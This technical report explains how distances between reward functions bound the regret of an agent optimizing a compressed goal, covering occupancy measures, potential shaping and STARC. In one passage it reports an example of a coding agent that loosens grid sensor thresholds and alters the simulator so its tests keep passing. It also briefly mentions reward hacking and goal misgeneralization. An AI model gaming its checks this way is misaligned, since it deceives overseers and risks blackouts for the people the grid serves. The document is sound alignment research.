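# Distances between reward functions as measures of what a compressed goal loses

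## Goals as reward functions, and what it means to compress one

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback, people usually state a goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent can take. When this rule is too long to store or too slow to evaluate, the agent has to optimize a simpler approximation. In this report, the true reward is the full rule and the compressed reward is the approximation. A distance between the two is one way to measure how much of the goal is lost.

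*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists storage demands among the few reasons an artificial agent might have to change its own final goals. If part of the agent's utility function (its scoring of outcomes) takes a lot of resources to store or process, and is unlikely enough to matter, the agent has reason to discard it. This reasoning includes the resources saved and the probability that the discarded part will matter, but not how much the agent would lose if it did. Without some estimate of that loss, the agent can't tell whether simplifying the goal is worthwhile.

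Limits on computation can force the same substitution. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) concerns trained networks that themselves pursue an objective. It uses the term "approximate alignment" for a network whose internal objective matches the training objective except for an error that comes from having to represent it inside the network. A network without the capacity to represent the training objective faithfully cannot eliminate that error. The paper compares this to human evolution. People care about food, company and avoiding pain, which are easy to evaluate, rather than about spreading their genes. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later before having a reason to avoid it.

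Sometimes a goal is compressed when a designer communicates it to an agent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer whose preferences are too complex to codify. The designer sends the agent a k-bit message, and the agent constructs its reward function from that message alone. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross set thresholds, so the agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator to keep the tests passing. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

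People seem to shorten their goals too. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) had participants learn which key to press for each of six images, with "goal" and "nongoal" figures as feedback. The figures varied in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks a single feature determined which figures were goals (all the filled ones, say), while in others participants had to use all three features. The 51 participants in the analysis learned more accurately in the one-feature blocks, although they saw each goal figure equally often in both. Molinaro and Collins take this as support for the idea that people replace a list of goals with a short rule, but they leave open how the brain would do it. The short rule in their task classifies every figure correctly, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm done when a simpler goal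 is wrong in some cases.

### The decision process

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function τ, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state s' after the agent takes action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s') to every transition, so with finitely many states and actions it is a list of |S| × |A| × |S| numbers. With ten thousand states and ten actions, the list has a billion entries.

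A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return, J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 instead of growing without limit.

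Regret is the return, measured by the true reward, that an agent loses by following policy π₂ instead of π₁, written J(π₁) − J(π₂). It depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by a thousand multiplies the regret by a thousand without changing the task. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses normalized regret, which divides regret by the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can reach under the true reward. For example, a regret of 5 is trivial when returns range from 0 to 10,000 but is the largest possible loss when they range from 0 to 5.

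The return depends on what the policy does and on how the reward function scores it, and only the scoring changes when somebody compresses the goal. The occupancy measure separates the two. For each transition, it records how often the policy makes that transition, with later occurrences discounted:

η_π(s, a, s') = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s')

To recover the return, write the expected reward at step t as a sum over transitions, each reward times its probability, and then change the order of the two sums. The discounted probabilities collect into η_π, and what remains is

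J(π) = Σ η_π(s, a, s') R(s, a, s') = η_π · R

where the sum runs over all transitions. This is a dot product: multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results. Suppose there is one state with two actions, worth 2 and 0, that γ is 0.9, and that the policy takes the first action a quarter of the time. The discounted frequencies total 10, of which 2.5 belong to the first action and 7.5 to the second, and the return is 2.5 × 2 + 7.5 × 0 = 5.

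The environment alone determines which occupancy measures an agent can achieve. Skalse and colleagues describe this set as a polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners (usually in many dimensions), on which the return is a linear function. Replacing the goal changes the slope of that function. An agent that optimizes the new goal does worse by the original one when the change moves the highest point to a different corner.

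The dot product also isolates the part of the change that does the harm. Write R for the true reward and R̂ for the compressed one, and let the agent move from a policy with occupancy measure η to one with η'. The change in true return is

(η' − η) · R = (η' − η) · R̂ + (η' − η) · (R − R̂)

The first term on the right is the improvement measured by the agent's compressed reward R̂, and the second comes from the error in R̂. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on recovering reward functions from demonstrations, bounds the second term. In a task of H steps, that term has magnitude at most 2H times the largest error R̂ makes on any one step, so an improvement under R̂ that exceeds this bound is also an improvement under the original reward.

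### Metrics and pseudometrics

Mathematically, a distance is a metric if it is never negative, is the same in both directions, obeys the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), and is zero only between an object and itself. The last condition is too strict for goals, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the preferences among policies. An agent that switched from the original rewards to the doubled ones would lose nothing, so the distance between them should be zero.

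A pseudometric is like a metric, except that two different items can be at distance zero. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) consider a pseudometric usually the best choice for reward functions, and they show how the triangle inequality helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate. One can evaluate it a limited number of times to build a stand-in within a distance ε of it, then compare any number of candidates with the stand-in. Each candidate's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in. By the same inequality, when an agent simplifies its goal in stages, the total distance is never more than the sum of the distances between successive stages.

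### Rate and distortion

Lossy compression gives up exact recovery of the original, which lossless compression allows, in exchange for a shorter description. A photograph of a million pixels at 24 bits each takes 24 million bits, and a compressed file a tenth of that size may look the same. The rate is the number of bits in the description, and the distortion measures what the compression loses. For pictures, the distortion is commonly the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest rate that keeps the distortion under a chosen limit. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the length of the designer's message, k bits, corresponds to the rate.

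All of this takes a distortion measure as given, and a poor one will allocate bits badly. Squared error, for example, is convenient to compute but may not reflect how good an image looks to a person. In *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, Blau and Michaeli (2019) note that low distortion, as usually measured, does not guarantee high perceptual quality, and that improving one often worsens the other. They prove that requiring high perceptual quality generally means using more bits or accepting more distortion.

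An agent given a compressed reward function R̂ searches for the policies that R̂ scores highest, and a policy can score high because it is good or because R̂ overrates it. One error in the wrong place can therefore determine everything the agent does, while thousands of errors on transitions it would never choose have no effect. The number of errors and their average size do not distinguish these cases. A distortion measure for goals has to use the true goal to score what an optimizer would do with the compressed one.

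Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, reach a similar view of decision-makers with limited capacity. In their account, the distortion function separates useful bits from irrelevant ones, and the natural choice of function is the expected shortfall between the best action and the chosen one, which is a form of regret. However, they compress the agent's beliefs about its environment into an action, so the shortfall follows directly. A compressed goal has to be optimized before it yields an action, and the regret depends on how thorough that optimization is and on the environment in which it takes place.

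### Three outcomes

The difficulty appears even when an agent makes a single choice among three outcomes with true values (1, 0.9, 0). The compressed reward assigns them (0.9, 1, 0), which swaps the order of the two good outcomes but keeps both well above the bad one. Because there is only one decision, there is nothing to discount, and a policy's occupancy measure is the probability it gives to each outcome.

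The agent maximizes the compressed reward and picks the second outcome, so its occupancy measure is (0, 1, 0) and its true return is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The regret is 0.1, and because true returns run from 0 to 1, the normalized regret is also 0.1. A policy that only has to score at least as well as the first outcome under the compressed reward can lose a little more. The guarantee in *Beyond Imitation* also gives a loss of 0.1. Moving from the first outcome to the second gains 0.1 under the compressed reward. The largest error is 0.1 and H is 1, so the guarantee subtracts 0.2 from that gain, which allows a true loss of up to 0.1.

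The same goal, (1, 0.9, 0), can also be compressed to (1, 0, 0), which records only which outcome is best. Its value for the second outcome is off by 0.9, nine times the largest error in (0.9, 1, 0), yet the agent picks the first outcome and loses nothing. If the first outcome is unavailable, (0.9, 1, 0) becomes the better version because the agent still chooses the better of the two remaining outcomes. Under (1, 0, 0) those outcomes have equal value, so the agent may choose the worse one and lose 0.9, the full difference between them.

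Gleave and colleagues give a similar example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, then goes for C, the worst of the three. They use the example to argue against the common practice of judging a reward function by training an agent on it and watching the result, because this tests the reward function only in the environment used for the trial. Skalse and colleagues object to the same practice because it takes a lot of computation and because a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function. A distance computed directly from the two reward functions could replace the training run if it gave reliable information about regret.

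One question in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a programme for the mathematical study of learned goals, is how similar two goals must be for maximizing one to be good, or at least harmless, by the standard of the other. For a compressed goal, this divides into two questions. The first is which distances between R and R̂ bound the regret. The second is what the bound requires us to assume about the environment and the transitions the agent will make in it, or about how hard the agent optimizes. The answers depend on each other. If the bound must hold whichever outcomes are available, the distance between (1, 0, 0) and the true reward must be large. If we can assume that all three outcomes are always available and that the agent always takes the one with the highest score, that distance can be zero.

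## Why closeness in parameters, values or rankings can mislead

R and R̂ are easiest to compare by their weights, the values they assign, their rankings of outcomes, or the behaviour of agents trained on them. Each comparison can show near-perfect agreement even when the agent loses everything, and most can also show poor agreement when it loses nothing.

### Parameters

If a neural network computes the reward, the stored goal is a list of weights, so the distance between two lists seems a natural way to compare two goals. Suppose the input x is the change in a battery's charge and the network has two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies by an outgoing weight. The reward is the sum of the two results. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights are 3 and −5, the reward is 3 for each unit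 of charge gained and −5 for each unit lost.

Listed unit by unit, the network's weights are (1, 3, −1, −5). Swapping the two units changes the list to (−1, −5, 1, 3) but leaves every reward the same. The straight-line distance between these lists is about 11.7, while a network with all four weights at zero, whose reward is always zero, is only 6 away from the original.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) surveys changes that move a network's parameters without altering its function. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d hidden units has d! equivalent orderings, or about 3.6 million for ten units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a thousand and dividing its outgoing weights by a thousand also leaves the output unchanged.

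Two lists of weights can also be very close but express very different goals. Suppose a delivery agent's true reward is the number of deliveries minus 0.001 for every gram of solvent spilled. Storing the weights to two decimal places rounds 0.001 to 0, a tiny change in the parameters. One plan makes 10 deliveries and spills nothing, for a true reward of 10. Another makes 12 deliveries and spills 50 kilograms, for a true reward of 12 − 50 = −38. With the rounded weights, the plans score 10 and 12, so the agent chooses the second.

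Experiments on language models show that the size of a change in the weights is a poor predictor of its effect. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024), multiplying one particular weight by ten in a 13-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to about 4,363. Altering weights in other positions had no noticeable effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing a few known critical weights ruined all five models tested this way, whereas removing the largest weights had no effect on two other models. These networks predict text instead of scoring transitions, but a reward function stored in a large network could be just as fragile.

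### Values

Comparing the rewards themselves avoids the problem of equivalent weights. The usual choice is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Multiplying the true values of the three outcomes in the earlier example, (1, 0.9, 0), by 100 gives (100, 90, 0). The L2 distance between the two is about 133, yet an agent behaves the same way under both.

Multiplying the original values by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives (0.01, 0.009, 0) and (−0.01, −0.009, 0), which are 0.027 apart. An agent that maximizes the negative version picks the third outcome, the worst under the original values, and its normalized regret is 1. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that εR and −εR order all policies in opposite ways however small ε is, unless R is constant.

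Scale affects the average squared error in the same way. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study a procedure that samples N responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes the squared error but never the response returned. Gleave and colleagues add that these distances change under potential shaping, an adjustment to the rewards that never changes how policies rank.

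Gleave and colleagues point out that every distance becomes zero if one tries to remove the effect of scale by choosing the multiple of each reward function that brings the two closest together. This is because shrinking both functions towards zero brings any pair together.

### Average error on a test set

Averaging the error over a sample of transitions can also mislead, even when the scales match. For example, a state might have a million actions, all with a true reward of 1 except for one bad action with a true reward of 0. The compressed reward is exact for every action except the bad one, to which it assigns 10. If the test draws actions uniformly, the average error is 10 divided by a million, or 0.00001, and a test of a thousand random actions has a 99.9% chance of missing the mistake. An agent that maximizes the compressed reward still finds the bad action, takes it at every step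 and receives a true reward of 0.

The test distribution describes what the agent might encounter before it optimizes R̂, but optimizing R̂ changes what it encounters. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same shift in language models, where developers train the reward model on reference data and then rely on it in the regions that the optimized policy favours.

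Gleave and colleagues built a reward function to exploit this. In their simulated maze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward is identical to the true one except near a single state on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it gives more reward than at the goal. After rescaling and shaping Mirage to fit the true reward as closely as possible, they measured its average error on transitions from an agent acting at random. The error was about 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward.

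When the test transitions came from an agent that switched between random and expert behaviour, the measured error rose to about 0.6. This agent often got around the wall and then wandered away from the goal, so it encountered the mirage. Broader test data help, but somebody has to choose them before knowing where the optimized agent will go.

### Rankings

One could avoid the problem of scale by comparing only rankings. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that most benchmarks for learned reward functions do this, by measuring the proportion of pairs that the reward function ranks correctly.

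Suppose R̂ ranks 100 outcomes correctly, except that it scores the worst one highest. The outcomes form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and R̂ misorders only the 99 that include the worst outcome. It orders 98% of pairs correctly, but an agent that maximizes R̂ picks the worst outcome. If R̂ instead ranks the top 50 outcomes correctly and the bottom 50 in reverse, it misorders 1,225 pairs and its accuracy falls to 75%, but the agent picks the best outcome.

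Ranking accuracy also ignores how much reward a mistake loses. Swapping the top two outcomes of (1, 0.9, 0) gets one pair in three wrong, and the agent loses 0.1. The same swap in (1, 0.1, 0) gives the same accuracy, but the agent loses 0.9. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes a stricter measure that counts a success only when the preferred response beats all three alternatives. This would catch the mistake in the 100-outcome example, but it would still count losses of 0.1 and 0.9 as the same failure.

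Sriraman and Block prove that the pairwise error can approach zero while the regret grows without limit. In their construction, R̂ gives the same top score to a group of outcomes. A few of these are worthless, and the others can have arbitrarily high value. The result depends on the rewards having no upper limit. As a share of the range of true returns, the loss their proof guarantees shrinks along with the pairwise error. The 100-outcome example is worse by this measure, since the agent there loses the whole range.

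Accuracy is more informative when the agent doesn't search very hard. Sriraman and Block consider a policy's win rate, which is how often its outcome beats one drawn from a reference policy. If the policy makes no outcome more than M times as likely as the reference policy does, its win rates under R and R̂ differ by at most M times the pairwise error. For an agent that takes the best-scoring of five random draws from the 100 outcomes, M is at most 5 and the pairwise error is about 0.02, so the win rates differ by at most about 0.1. The worst outcome appears among the five draws only about 5% of the time. For an agent that searches all 100 outcomes, M is 100 and the limit is about 2, which is uninformative because two win rates can never differ by more than 1.

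Even a reward function that ranks outputs perfectly can be a poor guide for an agent that learns gradually. Razin and colleagues study policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps towards higher reward. These methods learn slowly if R̂ gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the starting policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by a thousand multiplies the bound by ten.

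Some ranking errors, however, do no harm in this kind of training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors on outputs the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect. They also find that an error can help, because a policy can get stuck on a mediocre output it already produces often, and scoring that output too low pushes the policy away from it. Their analysis uses a simplified policy with exact gradients, but it still shows that the harm from an error depends on the learner as well as on the two reward functions.

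### Trained policies

Training an agent on R̂ and scoring its behaviour with R measures regret directly, but only in one environment. In the example of outcomes A, B and C, the wrong ranking shows only when A is out of reach. Changing how reliably the agent moves can also expose a difference. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions on a small grid, and one of the functions includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. When every move succeeds, both functions lead to the same best route, so a test would find no difference between them. When the agent may slip, the best route under the function with the cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling.

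*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a similar result for training. An agent trained to maximize expected return can achieve nearly the best possible score while pursuing a goal other than the intended one, and the difference appears only when the environments shift towards ones where the two goals require different behavior.

A policy may also do badly because of how it was trained, and in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, training greatly changed how good two reward functions appeared. Both came from a method that learns a reward function from demonstrations and trains a policy alongside it. The policies trained this way earned true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as agents trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same reward functions earned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards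 were reasonable on the transitions the original policies made but not on those a new policy tried.

Testing reward functions by training policies on them can also be slow. In one of Gleave and colleagues' simplest tasks, in which an agent moves along a line towards a target, training a single policy took over 16 minutes. At that rate, testing five reward functions with three training runs each would take more than four hours. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that letting an agent learn by trial and error may be unsafe in healthcare or autonomous driving.

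### What a limit on the largest error guarantees

One naive measure does come with a guarantee. Suppose that R and R̂ differ by at most ε on every transition, including those that no test would sample. Write Ĵ(π) for a policy's return under R̂. The discounted frequencies in an occupancy measure total 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so for any policy

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| = |η_π · (R − R̂)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

Let π* be the best policy under R and π̂ the best under R̂. The regret splits into three parts:

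J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Each of the other two is at most ε/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

The proof doesn't use the transition function, so the guarantee holds in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. No tighter guarantee is possible without further assumptions. If two actions have true rewards of 2ε and 0 and R̂ assigns ε to both, the agent may choose the worse one at every step and lose exactly 2ε/(1 − γ).

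Gleave and colleagues prove a version for the average error under a coverage assumption. If, at every step, π* and π̂ each make any given transition with at most K times its probability in the test distribution, the regret is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times the average absolute error. In the example with a million actions, K is a million. With γ = 0.9 and an average error of 0.00001, the bound on regret is 200, which is uninformative because returns only run from 0 to 10. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a similar result for language models, with a coverage factor that can be unbounded when the optimized policy often produces outputs that are rare in the data.

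The maximum-error guarantee is more useful when true returns span a wider range. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows a regret of up to 2, which is the whole range if returns run from 0 to 2. If the true reward varies by no more than 2ε across all transitions, the guarantee never rules out a regret as large as the whole range.

The range of returns can be small even when individual rewards are large compared with ε. Let γ be 0.99, and let the agent make one choice at the start. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while going right gives no reward. True returns therefore run from 0 to 1, but with ε = 0.01 the guarantee allows a regret of 2. Suppose R̂ is 0.01 too low at every step on the left and 0.01 too high at every step on the right. The discounted errors on each side add up to 1, so under R̂ the return is 0 for going left and 1 for going right. The agent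 goes right and has a regret of 1, the whole range, although no single reward was wrong by more than 0.01.

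## What a useful distance must ignore and what it must guarantee

A useful distance should be zero between two reward functions that express the same goal. When the goals differ, it should reflect how much an agent loses by optimizing one instead of the other. Having the same goal is usually defined as ranking all policies in the same order.

### Changes that keep policies in the same order

The simplest such change is positive scaling. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

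Potential shaping came from attempts to speed up learning with extra rewards, which can backfire. One agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that cannot have this effect. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s'. If states near the destination have high potential, the agent gains reward as it approaches and loses it as it rides away.

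Over the first T steps, the additions come to

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potential of each state in between appears twice with the same discount, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the order stays the same. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the route.

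Consider an environment with two states, x and y, and two actions, stay and move, which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward function R₁ gives 1 whenever a step ends in y. Shaping it with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10 produces R₂:

| State and action | R₁ | Added by shaping | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x, move | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| y, stay | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| y, move | 0 | −10 | −10 |

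The L2 distance between the two lists of rewards is about 13.5, but the goal is the same. If an agent starts in x, moving to y and staying there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under R₁ and a single reward of 10 under R₂. Moving back and forth forever earns about 5.26 under both, and staying in x earns nothing under either. If the agent starts in y, every policy earns exactly 10 less under R₂ than under R₁.

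Shaping doesn't change the goal, but it does affect learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner makes the same updates whether its rewards are shaped with a potential or that potential is added to its initial estimates of each action's value. Shaping therefore works like a hint about which states are good.

Adding a constant c to every reward is also a form of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state, but only if the task never ends. If the task can end, the potential has to be zero in the final states for the sum to cancel, and a nonzero constant potential does not meet that condition. An extra reward of 1 per step would then give the agent a reason to put off finishing.

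Shaping also depends on the discount factor. Setting Φ(y) to 20 in the two-state example gives rewards of 0, 19, −1 and −20, and with γ = 0.9 the best policy is still to go to y and stay there. With γ = 0.99, an agent using the same rewards would lose 100 by staying in y forever but only 20 by leaving for x and remaining there, so it avoids y. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a very small change in the discount factor can give different best policies to reward functions that differ only by shaping.

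For a fixed discount factor, however, shaping is safe in every environment, because the proof does not depend on the transition function. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the rewards might change which policies are best. Jenner and colleagues extend this result to designers who know something about the environment, such as that it is a grid with walls in unknown places. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition, provided that the agent might be able to choose which of the possible next states it enters.

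A designer who knows the transition probabilities can change more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) introduced S'-redistribution, which shifts reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If a raffle ticket wins 1% of the time, for example, a reward of 100 for winning has the same expected value per ticket as a reward of 1 for buying a ticket, win or lose. A policy's return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state and on the expected reward for doing so, so S'-redistribution leaves every policy's return unchanged. It also allows any change to the reward for an impossible transition, such as staying in x and ending up in y.

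This freedom disappears when the probabilities change. Rewards of −593 for winning and 7 for losing also give an expected value of 1 per ticket when 1% of tickets win. If 2% win, the expected value becomes −5, and an agent that can earn 0 by keeping its money stops buying. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same construction can produce any expected reward in the new environment, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

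### The best policy and the rest of the order

An agent that always finds the best policy doesn't need the whole order. In the earlier example of A, B and C, swapping B and C does no harm while A is available.

Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for both kinds of agreement. In a given environment, R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies if and only if some function ψ of states satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s)

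for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. The function ψ sets the value of each state under the new rewards. It can be anything, as long as the optimal actions achieve that value and all the others fall short. The condition says nothing about how far short they fall, so R₂ can score a nearly perfect action below a disastrous one.

Agreement about the whole order is stricter. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. The arguments above show that these changes preserve the order. To show that no others do, Skalse and Abate use the fact that return is linear on the polytope of occupancy measures. If two returns J₁ and J₂ rank all the points of the polytope in the same way, they must therefore satisfy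 J₁ = aJ₂ + b for some positive a. Scaling R₂ by a and shaping it to add b then gives every policy the same return as it has under R₁. Counting dimensions then shows that reward functions with identical returns can differ only by S'-redistribution and by shaping whose potential averages zero over the starting states.

The 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues suggests it may be prudent to preserve the whole order, because learning algorithms often don't find the best policy in practice. The same caution applies to an agent with a compressed goal, because its best option may become unavailable, as A did.

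### How many of the numbers matter

The theorem also gives the amount of a reward function that an agent can discard without changing the order of policies. Of its |S||A||S| dimensions, one for each transition, only the expected reward for each state and action matters, which leaves |S||A|. Shaping makes another |S| dimensions irrelevant, one for the potential of each state. This leaves

|S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1)

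With 10 states and 4 actions, the full list has 400 numbers. S'-redistribution accounts for 360 dimensions and shaping for 10, so 30 remain. A policy in this environment also has 30 free numbers, because three probabilities in each state determine the fourth. Positive scaling doesn't change the order of policies either, so only the direction of the remaining 30-dimensional vector affects it.

In the two-state environment, 2 of the 8 numbers remain. One way to obtain them is to calculate, for each state, how much the agent gains by moving once and then staying put forever instead of staying put from the start. Under R₁, this gain is 10 in x, where moving gives access to the rewards in y, and −10 in y, where moving gives them up. R₂ gives the same two gains. Another reward function for this environment ranks policies in the same order if and only if its gains in x and y are 10 and −10 multiplied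 by the same positive constant.

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues point out a parallel with utility theory. For a single choice, two utility functions give the same preferences over all lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. With three outcomes, ignoring the constant removes one of the three dimensions, which matches the formula for one state and three actions.

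These counts apply only to a fixed environment. If the agent may face any transition probabilities, S'-redistribution is no longer safe, and 390 of the 400 dimensions matter instead of 30. An agent that knows its environment can therefore discard far more of its goal than one that doesn't, although the number of bits it needs also depends on how precisely it must store the rest.

### Sound and complete distances

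A rule for when a distance should be zero doesn't determine how large it should be otherwise. A distance could be 0 for any two reward functions that rank policies in the same order and 1 for every other pair, but it would then treat a rounding error that changes the order the same as a complete reversal of the goal.

Skalse and colleagues, again in *STARC*, define two properties that connect a distance d to regret. As before, J is the return under the true reward R, and Ĵ is the return under the compressed reward R̂. A distance is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all reward functions R and R̂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

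J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

The condition Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) covers every switch from π₁ to π₂ that looks acceptable under the compressed reward. The left side of the bound is the regret from that switch, and max J − min J is the range of true returns over all policies. Dividing both sides by this range would bound the normalized regret, but the definition multiplies by the range instead to avoid dividing by zero when all policies are equally good. The constant U can depend on the environment but must be the same for every pair of reward functions.

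A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R and R̂, at least one pair of policies satisfies Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) and

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

Soundness limits the damage from every acceptable switch, whereas completeness requires only one switch bad enough to justify the distance. Completeness also requires the distance between two reward functions to be zero when each makes all policies equally good. This needs a separate condition because the range of returns is then zero, so the inequality holds however large the distance is.

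The distance that is 0 when the orders agree and 1 otherwise is sound, with U = 1, because normalized regret can't exceed 1 and is never positive when the orders agree. It isn't complete, because it assigns 1 even to pairs whose worst regret is arbitrarily small. A distance that is always zero is complete but not sound. The L2 distance is neither, as the earlier examples of rescaled and reversed rewards show.

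If a distance has both properties, the worst normalized regret lies between L · d and U · d. Skalse and colleagues prove that such distances exist, but the definitions don't limit the constants. With U = 1,000, soundness guarantees nothing unless the distance is below 0.001.

### The worst pair of policies

Soundness covers all acceptable switches, including those that end at a policy the agent would abandon if it kept optimizing. When an agent chooses among three outcomes with true values (1, 0.9, 0) and compressed values (0.9, 1, 0), maximizing the compressed values loses only 0.1, but the worst-case regret over all acceptable switches is higher.

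Under the compressed values, the first outcome scores 0.9. A policy that picks the second outcome 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time also scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so switching to it is acceptable under those values. The true return is 1 for the first outcome and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the mixed policy. The regret is therefore 0.19, and normalizing doesn't change it because true returns run from 0 to 1.

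No acceptable switch has a regret above 0.19. Let p be the drop in the first outcome's probability and q the drop in the second's, where either drop can be negative. The regret is p + 0.9q. The switch is acceptable only if 0.9p + q ≤ 0, so q is at most −0.9p. The regret is therefore at most p − 0.81p = 0.19p, which is at most 0.19 because p can't exceed 1.

Taking all pairs into account also changes which compression is better. The version (1, 0, 0) loses no true reward if the agent always reaches the best policy, but it makes a switch from the second outcome to the third acceptable, and that switch loses 0.9. By the worst-case standard, (0.9, 1, 0) is better because its largest loss is 0.19, compared with 0.9 for (1, 0, 0).

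This standard is reasonable for an agent that stops at the first improvement it finds or can't reach every outcome, but it counts losses that will never occur if the agent reliably finds the optimum. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

### Dividing by the range of returns

One could instead divide regret by the L2 norm of the true reward function, the square root of the sum of its squared values. But shaping changes this norm without changing the goal. In the two-state example, the norm is about 1.4 for R₁ and 14.1 for R₂. An agent that starts in x and stays there, instead of moving to y, loses 10 under either reward function. Dividing this loss by the norm gives about 7.1 for R₁ and 0.71 for R₂. Dividing it by the range of returns gives 1 for both, which is more informative because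 it shows that the agent has lost as much as it could.

Skalse and colleagues make the related argument that the norm can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return. A small regret may then be most of what the agent could have gained, and dividing it by the norm would hide this.

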